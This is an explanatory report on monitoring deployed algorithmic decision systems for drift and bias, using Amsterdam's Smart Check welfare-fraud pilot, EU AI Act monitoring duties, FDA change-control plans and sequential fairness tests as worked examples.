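Amsterdam tried to do nearly everything right before it used an algorithm on welfare applicants. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) traces the project, called Smart Check, from 2019. Caseworkers decide which applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and catch more errors by using a model, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

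The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 items, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers excluded nationality and gender, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city completed a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and a security scan. It also planned to train staff not to trust the score too readily.

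The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the experiment. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for it to end, arguing that the checks were disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but went ahead with the experiment.

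Amsterdam then tested the model on about a year of earlier applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results, which depend heavily on which measure is used.

| Measure, original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
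|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those in the group with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants were worse off by the last measure. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, correcting one of these measures makes another worse.

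To correct the model, the city changed the weight of cases in the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other cases. Wrongful flags then fell almost equally on both groups. The correction also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

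In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited one. The threshold was probably too low, since over half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed.

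The city's evaluation was more favourable to the model. According to a summary on openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the project, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to settle because the accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, and the journalists relied on totals that the city calculated for them. With 1,600 applications divided into groups, some of the gaps may also be due to chance. But neither account shows that the model was free of discrimination, which the city had made a condition of continuing.

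Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of meeting that condition. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city council backed the alderman's decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The corrected model would probably have passed an audit before the pilot on the city's chosen measure of bias. The live test exposed the problem, and a condition set in advance made it easier to stop using the model. However, applicants then went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own tests, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and that older process was left uncorrected.

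The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. It still states the city's view from before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

### What should reopen an assessment

Smart Check was a pilot, so the city had to make a decision when it ended. An agency that already uses a system in its routine work needs other reasons to reassess it.

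A calendar date is the simplest trigger for reassessment, because it doesn't depend on anybody noticing a problem. It suits slow changes, such as investigators spending a little less time on each flagged file every month. But as the hiring example shows, a yearly review can leave a sudden change unexamined for months.

Assessors should check each new version of the model again for errors and group differences, including for groups that the change was not meant to affect. Amsterdam's correction for nationality, for example, made things worse for parents.

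A new use can change the consequences of a system's errors even if the software stays the same. Suppose the benefits agency starts using its fraud score to choose existing claimants for re-examination. The error rate may not change, but a mistaken flag could now lead to a demand that a claimant repay money she has already spent on rent. Users can also gradually change how they use a system, without anyone deciding to. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, note that people change what they ask a generative model as they gain experience with it, so their questions move away from those in the original tests.

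The population can change too. Suppose the government opens the benefit to more freelancers, and the share of the agency's claimants with irregular earnings rises from a fifth to two-fifths. If the number of claims and the error rate for each group stay the same, the agency will wrongly flag 2,250 honest claims a year instead of 1,500. Its earlier estimate of total harm will then be much too low, even though the model is as accurate for each group as before.

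An incident should reopen the assessment at once, and a single case can be enough. If a claimant is evicted because a flag held up her payment, the agency knows that its account of the safeguards is wrong. The agency should not just wait for incidents, though, because it will not hear of them all. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues similarly argue that complaints and serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own for monitoring medical AI, and they compare the monitoring they recommend to the ongoing evaluation of clinicians' practice.

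An agency does not have to repeat the whole assessment each time. If the system is used on a new population, the agency needs new numbers and perhaps new safeguards, but it can keep the description of the software. It helps to record beside each answer what would make it out of date.

### Changes planned in advance

Before releasing a high-risk AI system, the provider must show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, in a procedure called a conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must repeat the procedure after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will continue to use the system.

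A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) excludes changes to the system or its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

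The company behind the fraud score could therefore retrain it monthly on new claims without a new conformity assessment, provided it had planned the retraining and documented the expected effects. Rebuilding the score to estimate how much money a claimant could repay would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment. An influx of freelancers would not trigger the rule, because the system itself would not have changed, but the agency would have to notice the influx and update its FRIA.

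The provider also has a lot of control over the process. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, it carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it writes the plan for future changes and then judges whether a change falls within it. Certificates from outside bodies expire after at most four years for Annex III systems, but the fraud score needs no such certificate, so no expiry date forces a new conformity assessment.

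The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews manufacturers' plans for modifying medical devices before they make the changes. Congress gave it explicit authority over these "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

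For example, a company that makes software for detecting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The company could promise to release the update only if the software still found at least 90 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. Because the company has to set this standard before it sees the results, it can't lower the standard to pass an update it has already paid for.

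### Do frequent updates make reassessment endless?

Providers can reasonably object that software changes too often for anyone to keep reassessing it. Suppose a full reassessment takes the benefits agency 30 working days and the provider updates the score every two weeks. Two more updates would arrive before the agency finished reassessing the first, and reassessing all 26 updates in a year would take 780 working days, more than three full-time jobs.

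Setting limits in advance removes most of that work. The agency could run a half-day test on each update, comparing error rates for the groups it is worried about, and reopen the assessment only if a result crosses a limit. With two such reopenings and one yearly review, the total is 103 working days, which is still a lot of work, particularly for a small town.

Small changes can add up undetected under this arrangement if the agency compares each update only with the previous one. Suppose it accepts any fall in an impact ratio of up to 0.02, and every monthly update lowers the ratio by 0.01. All twelve updates pass, even though the ratio falls from 0.92 to 0.80 over the year. If the agency instead compares each update with the version it originally assessed, the third update fails.

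The objection is harder to answer for systems built on general-purpose models, which can do so many tasks that a half-day test will cover few of them. The company that runs the model may also change it without telling the agency, which then does not know there is anything to test. Before signing the contract, the agency can ask for notice of changes and for the right to stay on a fixed version while it checks the next. It can also ask the provider to bundle routine updates, but not urgent security repairs, into quarterly releases. This would cut 26 tests a year to four, plus any tests of urgent repairs.

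## What is measured after deployment, and how is real change told from chance?

The benefits agency's everyday work produces most of the evidence it needs for monitoring. The agency can count the claims it receives, the scores the system gives them, the files investigators open and the complaints claimants make. Some of these counts become available much later than others, and each leaves something out.

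| What the agency can count | When it has the figure | What the figure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of claims with irregular earnings or empty fields | Same day | Whether the scores are still right |
| Outputs, such as the share of claims flagged | Same day | Whether the flags are right |
| Errors: flags where investigators find nothing wrong | After the investigation | Fraud that the system never flagged |
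| Differences between groups in any of these | With the underlying figure | Groups that the agency does not record |
| Overrides: flags that staff dismiss at first reading | Within days | Staff who have stopped questioning the score |
| Complaints | Within weeks | People who do not know that a score exists |
| Appeals that succeed | After months | People who give up |
| Outcomes, such as rent arrears and evictions | After months or years | Harm that only a landlord or a court records |

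A single measure can be ambiguous. If investigators used to dismiss 30 per cent of flags at first reading and now dismiss 10 per cent, the score may have improved, or the investigators may have started to trust it too much. The agency could find out which by asking a second investigator to read a sample of the same files without seeing the score.

Counts can give early warning of problems without anyone judging whether individual cases were decided correctly. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Missing inputs and late-arriving data were early signs of trouble, whereas figures based on patients' outcomes lagged because the outcomes were recorded late. The equivalent at the benefits agency would be a rise in the number of claims that reach the scoring software with the earnings field empty.

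### Changes in the inputs and changes in what they mean

X is all the information the system has about a claim, and Y is 1 if the claim is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. Drift can occur in P(X), which is how common each sort of claim is, or in P(Y | X), which is the probability that a claim of a given sort is fraudulent.

In input drift, the mix of claims changes, but a claim of a given sort is as likely to be fraudulent as before:

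P_new(X) ≠ P_old(X), while P_new(Y | X) = P_old(Y | X)

In concept drift, the relation between the claim and the truth changes:

P_new(Y | X) ≠ P_old(Y | X)

An influx of freelancers is input drift. For an example of concept drift, suppose the government stops requiring claimants to declare earnings below €200 a month. Payslips and bank statements look the same as last year, but many claims that would have been fraudulent are now honest. Fraudsters can also cause concept drift by learning which patterns get flagged and avoiding them.

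The agency can look for input drift as soon as claims arrive, by comparing them with the claims on which the provider trained the system. Financial firms often use the population stability index (PSI), which adds up one term for each category of an input:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.2 indicates a significant shift. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that such rules have no theoretical basis and no known error rates. In the earlier example of the freelancers, when the share of claimants with irregular earnings doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, the PSI for that input is 0.2 × ln 2 − 0.2 × ln 0.75, or 0.196. This is below the threshold, although the number of wrongful flags has risen by half. The PSI can also exceed 0.2 for an input that hardly affects the score.

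Concept drift is harder to detect. Solozobov added artificial drift to a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions and monitored it with a combination of signals that did not require knowing which transactions were fraudulent. The signals detected input drift every time, including when concept drift accompanied it. They missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, which no software could have detected from the inputs alone. To find this kind of drift, an agency has to learn which claims turned out to be fraudulent.

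### When the truth arrives late, or only for some people

Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its confirmed outcome the "blind period". For card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers notice charges they did not make, and for insurance claims it can last years. If the benefits agency takes three months to investigate a flag, a fault that begins in January will not show up in its error figures until April. Publishing results as investigations close would be quicker but misleading, because simple cases tend to close first. It is safer to group cases by the month they were flagged and wait until nearly all the cases in a group are closed.

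The agency also learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. In the earlier invented example, it finds fraud in 500 of the 2,000 claims it flagged, but does not know that another 500 fraudulent claims are among the 98,000 it didn't flag. It therefore can't tell whether the system catches half of all fraud or a tenth of it. If some fraudsters discover how to avoid a flag, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent may barely change.

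To fill this gap, the agency can investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. A sample of 1,000 would turn up about five frauds, but that result would be compatible with anything from about 160 to 1,140 missed frauds a year. The agency would also be investigating about 995 honest people, so it should keep paying claimants during the investigation.

Once every claim has some chance of investigation, the agency can correct for the uneven selection. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) weights each case by how common its type is in the population, divided by how likely the organisation was to select it. A flagged claim, which the agency always investigates, counts once, while an unflagged claim, which had a 1 in 98 chance of investigation, counts 98 times. The correction is impossible for any type of claim that has no chance of selection, so an agency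 that investigates only flagged claims cannot use it to account for the unflagged ones.

An agency that does not record a protected trait such as ethnicity might guess it from surnames, but wrong guesses make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose the system wrongly flags 4 per cent of honest claimants in one group and 1 per cent in another of the same size, and the guesses are right for 80 per cent of each group. The measured rates are then 3.4 and 1.6 per cent, so the first group's rate appears to be about twice the second's when it is really four times as high. Asking a random sample of claimants about their ethnicity avoids this error, although some will decline to answer.

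In small groups, error rates can swing widely by chance. If a group has 200 honest claimants and the system wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of them each year, the agency should expect three wrongful flags a year. Even if nothing changes, it will see six or more in about one year out of twelve. Pooling several years of data makes the rate more stable, but a real change then takes longer to detect.

### Why repeated checks mislead

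A conventional statistical test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the cases where nothing is wrong. That figure holds for a single test. If the agency runs an independent test every month for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

A monitoring team that tests ten groups every month runs 120 tests a year. At a 5 per cent significance level, at least one false alarm is almost certain, even if nothing has changed (99.8 per cent if the tests are independent). Staff who have chased several false alarms will take the next alarm less seriously.

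One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last. The agency could allow a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm in the first month and halve it every month after that, so that the total chance never exceeds 5 per cent. But by the twelfth month the allowed chance would be about 1 in 82,000, and only very strong evidence would set off an alarm.

People easily make the same mistake with charts on a monitoring dashboard, because they look at them every month and react to the dips. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) used data on 1.3 million loans to estimate how much of the movement in one such chart is noise. The chart shows the AUC of models that predict which American borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen loan that was paid off early than to one that was not. Xu simulated how the AUC would have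 moved if the relation between scores and early repayment had never changed, keeping each month's actual loans and number of repayments.

For a model retrained every year, the simulation reproduced 78 per cent of the variance in the monthly AUC from 2004 to 2015, and 70 per cent from 2016 to 2025. The margins of error are wide, with lower ends of 57 and 48 per cent, but a manager who ordered a review after every dip would probably have spent much of the time investigating dips that reflected no real change.

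### A test that allows constant checking

Chugg and colleagues replace the series of tests with a single imaginary bet that can run for as long as the system does. A sceptic bets that the system treats two groups differently, and if she becomes rich, that is evidence that it does.

1. She starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each round she chooses a stake, λ, between −½ and ½, using only the results she has already seen. A positive stake is a bet that the first group will have the higher result, and a negative stake is a bet on the second.
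3. She sees one result from each group, Y₁ and Y₂, both between 0 and 1, and updates her wealth: new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(Y₁ − Y₂)).
4. If her wealth reaches 20, she stops and declares the system unfair. Otherwise she plays another round.

Waiting until her wealth reaches 20 limits the chance of wrongly judging a fair system unfair to 5 per cent. If the two groups have the same average result, Y₁ − Y₂ averages zero, so no way of choosing stakes can make her wealth grow on average, and her expected wealth stays at 1. Suppose that, with a fair system, she has a probability p of ever reaching 20. The runs in which she stops at 20 contribute at least 20 × p to her expected wealth, and the other runs contribute at least zero, because her wealth never becomes negative. So 20 × p is at most 1, and p is at most 1/20, or 5 per cent. For a limit of 1 per cent, she would wait until her wealth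 reached 100.

Even if she checks after every case for years and stops whenever she likes, the chance that she ever raises a false alarm stays below 5 per cent. Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality.

Chugg and colleagues apply the test to a model's decisions, but it works for any result between 0 and 1, so the benefits agency can use it on the claims it has investigated. Suppose the system catches half of the fraud both among claimants with irregular earnings and among everyone else. In the earlier example, it then flags 1,000 claims from each group. Among claimants with irregular earnings, 90 per cent of the flags are baseless, compared with 60 per cent for the others.

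In each round, the agency takes one completed investigation from each group and records a 1 for each baseless flag. This example fixes the stake at ½ to keep the arithmetic simple. Wealth rises by 50% when only the first group's flag was baseless, falls by 50% when only the second group's was, and otherwise stays the same.

| Round | Irregular earnings | Other claimants | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
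|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.69 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.53 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.80 |

Four more wins in a row would bring the wealth to 19.2, and a fifth would bring it to 28.8 and set off the alarm. With these error rates, a typical run takes about 29 rounds. If both groups had the same error rate, wins and losses would be equally likely, and the wealth would tend to shrink because a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.75.

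In the real procedure, the stake starts at zero and a formula adjusts it after each round towards whichever side has been winning. The number of rounds needed to detect a gap grows roughly with 1 ÷ gap², so a gap half as large takes about four times as many. An organisation that wants to ignore trivial gaps can subtract a tolerance from the difference in each round. It then splits its starting wealth between two bets, one for each direction, and the threshold for each bet becomes 40. To compare five groups, it can run four bets side by side, each with a threshold of 80.

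Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction gave far too many false alarms. Halving the allowed false alarm rate each time fixed this but made detection slow. The betting test stayed within the allowed rate and was almost always the quickest for a given rate of false alarms. It also stayed within the allowed rate when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, whereas the halving method sometimes exceeded it.

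The test needs results that are a random draw from each group, or weights that correct for non-random selection. It may miss a gap that opens and closes quickly. If the test raises no alarm, that may only mean there have been too few cases so far. It also checks only the measure the agency has chosen, and a system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another, as Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check showed.

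### Runtime fairness monitors

A runtime monitor is a small program that runs alongside a system, reads each decision as it happens and updates an estimate of how fair the system is. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that produce a range after every event, for example "the difference in loan approval rates is between 0.02 and 0.10". The range can come with a pointwise guarantee, which means it has, say, a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at any one moment chosen in advance, or with a uniform guarantee, which means it has that chance of containing the true value at all moments together, including future ones.

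Anyone who plans to monitor continuously and act on the results needs the uniform guarantee, but its range is wider. After 1,000 applicants from each group, the paper's formulas give a range of about 0.09 either side of the estimate for the pointwise guarantee and about 0.19 for the uniform one.

Both guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The system must be a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state, and these probabilities must never change. If the system drifts, the monitor averages the old behaviour with the new. When part of the state is hidden, such as an applicant's credit score, the process must also have settled into a steady pattern, and the monitor needs a bound on how quickly the influence of its past states fades.

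In simulations of a bank and a college where every state was observable, updates took between 13 and 54 millionths of a second, and the estimates centred on the true values. In a lending simulation with hidden states, the monitor's estimated range still covered every possible value after about 700 million steps. Henzinger and colleagues calculate that narrowing the error to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations, largely because their bound was so conservative. The benefits agency would need millions of years to collect that many observations at 100,000 claims a year.

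*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical tool with weaker guarantees. The user writes a condition, such as "the approval rates of two groups differ by more than 0.1", and the software warns the user as soon as the estimated rates meet it. A live chart shows the rates and marks each time they meet the condition.

To prevent a burst of warnings in the first few days, FairMon can combine the data with a starting assumption, called a prior. For example, it can start with 100 imaginary people in each group, 50 of whom had the outcome. Real data gradually outweigh these imaginary people, but this happens slowly in a small group. If a group had only 20 members and the system rated all of them high-risk, the estimated high-risk rate would be 70 ÷ 120, or 58 per cent.

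The warnings come with no fixed limit on false alarms, so the user has to choose the threshold and the weight of the prior by experiment. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025), the study that led to FairMon, did this with simulated hiring. One company hired half of the men and half of the women, and another hired half of the men but only a fifth of the women. With a prior worth 24 people and a threshold of 0.1, the monitor gave constant warnings about the unfair company after roughly the 85th time step and no warnings about the fair one.

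In simulated university admissions, the number of warnings depended heavily on the weight given to the monitor's prior. When the prior had the weight of 80 people, a process that picked applicants at random set off 187 times as many warnings as one designed to equalise acceptance rates between the sexes. When it had the weight of 30, the random process set off only about six times as many. A badly tuned monitor therefore makes it much harder to tell a fair process from a doubtful one.

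The study also replayed 2013 and 2014 records from Broward County, Florida, for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A prediction that someone will reoffend within two years cannot be proved wrong until the two years are over. After that, the monitor took less than a month to detect that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Baumeister and colleagues argue that this delay matters comparatively little for a tool in long use, but a court would have relied on the ratings throughout the two years. Monitoring the share of each group rated high-risk would have given an earlier, though weaker, signal.

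FairMon can also read public data, such as the statements of reasons that the EU requires very large online platforms to file for each moderation decision. The researchers used these statements to examine Google's app store in December 2025. Software handled over 90 per cent of decisions about content in Italian and English throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80 per cent but came close to 100 per cent at weekends. The pattern could indicate a shortage of human moderators, but the monitor shows only that the share differs between languages, and finding the reason would take further work.

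### How deployed models degrade

Studies of models in use show that performance often declines, but the decline tends to come in bursts and can be missed if only the usual headline figure is checked. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a model built on 2016 survey data predicted severe tooth loss. Between 2016 and 2024, its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, but the number of actual cases fell from 101 per cent of the number predicted to 79 per cent.

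The AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual outcomes, can worsen while the ranking stays just as accurate. Calibration drifted in all four of the clinical systems that Kopanitsa studied, often before the ranking showed any change. The benefits agency flags every claim above a fixed score, so if the scores come to overstate the risk, it will investigate more honest people even though the ranking is as good as ever. An AUC chart is therefore a poor main alarm because, as Xu found, it can move a lot when nothing has changed, and it can also miss a real change.

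*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients likely to die or be admitted to hospital within 90 days. It found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the 2020 scores, after the pandemic had begun, the share of high-risk patients who did die or go into hospital had fallen from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent, and the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk had risen by an estimated 18,288.

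The study's figures suggest that the model had not become worse at picking out the sickest patients. In each year it caught about 48 per cent of those who died or went into hospital. But these outcomes became rarer, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent of patients, while the cut-off still labelled the top tenth as high-risk. Patients with that label were therefore at lower risk on average than before, and a new cut-off might have helped more than a new model.

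Retraining helps only to a limited extent. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compares a fixed model with regularly retrained ones over six simulated years. The fixed model had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for retraining every six months and 0.892 for retraining every three, so retraining more often brought no gain. Most of the decline came between 2020 and 2022. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged fraud detector's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of fraud caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions did 6 to 10 per cent better but also declined.

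The training method also affects how much a model's performance declines over time. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares models that predict suicide risk. Those trained only on data from the target population had lost more than 17 per cent of their AUC after eight years, while those trained with a method designed to withstand drift lost an average of 7.65 per cent over eight years.

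Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where a hospital eventually records whether the patient died or was admitted. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so a hiring tool could degrade just as much without any data to show it.

### Setting the alarm in advance

Regulators largely let organisations choose their own monitoring methods. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, US and European health regulators stress the importance of monitoring but do not specify how to detect declining performance. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods.

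An organisation therefore has to choose for itself how large a change it will tolerate and how many false alarms it will accept. The tolerance depends on the harm, so it belongs in the impact assessment. The limit on false alarms depends on the cost of responding to one. The table shows how both choices affect the approximate number of rounds before the benefits agency's betting test raises an alarm, with the best stake of up to ½.

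| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Wealth needed | Rounds if baseless flags are 90% v 60% | Rounds if baseless flags are 75% v 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 15 | 63 |
| 5% | 20 | 29 | 118 |
| 1% | 100 | 44 | 181 |

The agency completes about 83 investigations a month from each group, so even the slowest of these tests, the one with the strictest limit on false alarms, would finish in a little over two months. Waiting for the investigations would take longer, at three months, so in this case the agency would gain more by investigating faster than by accepting more false alarms.

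The agency wrongly flags about 900 claimants with irregular earnings a year. If they had the same rate of wrongful flags as everyone else, that number would be about 150, so each month without an alarm leads to roughly 60 more needless investigations. The agency should accept quite a few false alarms if each takes two days of an analyst's time, but fewer if an alarm automatically shuts down the system.

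A test that runs for years can also be slow to detect a problem, because the sceptic may lose much of her wealth while the system is fair and then have to win it back. If her wealth has fallen to 0.01, detecting the larger gap in the table at the 5 per cent limit takes about 73 rounds instead of 29. Starting a fresh test every month avoids this delay but removes the lifetime limit on false alarms. One of Xu's rules for mortgage models restarts in this way and guarantees that, if nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 months.

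Xu ran the two designs on the same data. Before downloading the loan records, Xu registered how far the relation between scores and early repayment could weaken before it counted as a problem. The test of that tolerance ran without restarting from 2016 to 2025 and raised no alarm, even for a model that had not been retrained since 2015. The restarting rule, which is designed to detect any change, raised an alarm about that model in April 2018. The two results are compatible because a relation can change and still remain within tolerance.

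The benefits agency could use both levels of sensitivity. When wealth reaches 5, an analyst checks for simple faults, such as a broken data feed. When it reaches 20, the agency reopens the impact assessment. The agency should set both numbers before the first result comes in, as with the planned changes to medical devices, so that nobody can raise the second limit from 20 to 40 when wealth reaches 18.

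## What do current laws require once a system is in use?

The benefits agency has to choose its own alarm limits because none of the main laws on high-risk systems sets how large a change an organisation may tolerate. The laws do specify who must monitor the system, what they must report, and sometimes how often they must check it again.

In the EU, the AI Act requires both the provider (Article 72) and the deployer (Article 26) to monitor the system. The provider must also report serious incidents under Article 73. The amending regulation of July 2026 left the wording of Articles 26 and 73 unchanged, but it changed the timetable, the help providers will get with their monitoring plans, and the office that receives some incident reports.

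### When the European duties start

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general application date, which the amendment did not move |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |
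| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. The amendment postponed the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems, set requirements for their design, and list the duties of providers and deployers, including Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, and the general start date of August 2026 still applies unless the Act gives a specific one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the provision, therefore lists August 2026 as the provision's start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats both articles as having applied since then to AI in certain regulated products.

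The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the high-risk rules as postponed, without mentioning exceptions. This reading makes more practical sense, because it is hard to say which providers have to report until the definition of a high-risk system applies, and a provider can't monitor compliance with requirements that have not started. A cautious maker of AI-equipped medical devices might still prefer to report a death.

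Under the European Union's amendment, a high-risk system that is on the market or in use before the rules start is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits agency starts using its fraud score in autumn 2027, it and the provider could go almost three years without any of these duties. Private employers have no final deadline, so an old hiring tool could stay outside the rules permanently. This gives the vendor a reason not to redesign it, even if a new design would be fairer.

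### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so the provider cannot simply wait for customers to complain. It uses the data to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, it must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose the benefits agency uses a second system to rank complaints by urgency. If that system ranks complaints from flagged claimants last, a mistaken flag will take longer to discover.

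The provider writes a monitoring plan and includes it in the system's technical documentation. It does not have to publish the plan, and must send it to the regulator only if the regulator asks. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company has to read the plan before the system goes on sale.

Article 72 doesn't specify what to measure or how often. A company could plan to check the fraud score's AUC once a year and call that systematic, although the AUC can stay almost the same while the scores increasingly overstate the risk. A good template could prevent this. The original Act required the Commission to set one in a binding act by February 2026. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 72*, requires only guidance that includes a template, by September 2027. The rules for Annex III systems start three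 months later, so a company that writes its plan earlier in 2027 may have to do so without the template.

Makers of many regulated products, such as medical devices, can add the new elements to their existing monitoring plans if the protection is equivalent. Banks and insurers that provide systems for credit scoring or insurance have a similar option. Monitoring does not cover the sensitive operational data of police forces that use a system, so a company that sells police software may never see the cases that would best reveal its errors.

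### The deployer's duties and the logs

Under Article 26, the agency must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the score, and monitor how the system operates. If the agency controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell claimants that it uses the system, which should make complaints a better source of evidence, since people rarely complain about a score they don't know about.

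The duty to monitor is continuous but can be very light. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions require only a monthly check that the software is running, a deployer can do just that and never compare error rates between groups. Article 26 sets no minimum frequency for monitoring. It requires regular reports only from deployers that identify people remotely after the event, such as police forces that run facial recognition on stored video. They must report each year on how they used the system.

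A more demanding part of Article 26 requires the agency to suspend use of the system if it has reason to believe that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. The agency must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It doesn't need proof of harm, but it judges for itself whether it has reason to act, and it is unlikely to find one if it measures very little.

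Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following EU financial rules on their internal governance. Those rules are mainly meant to keep institutions financially sound. They may help detect a credit-scoring system that leads a bank to approve too many bad loans, but they may be less useful for detecting one that leads it to reject reliable borrowers, because the bank never sees those borrowers repay.

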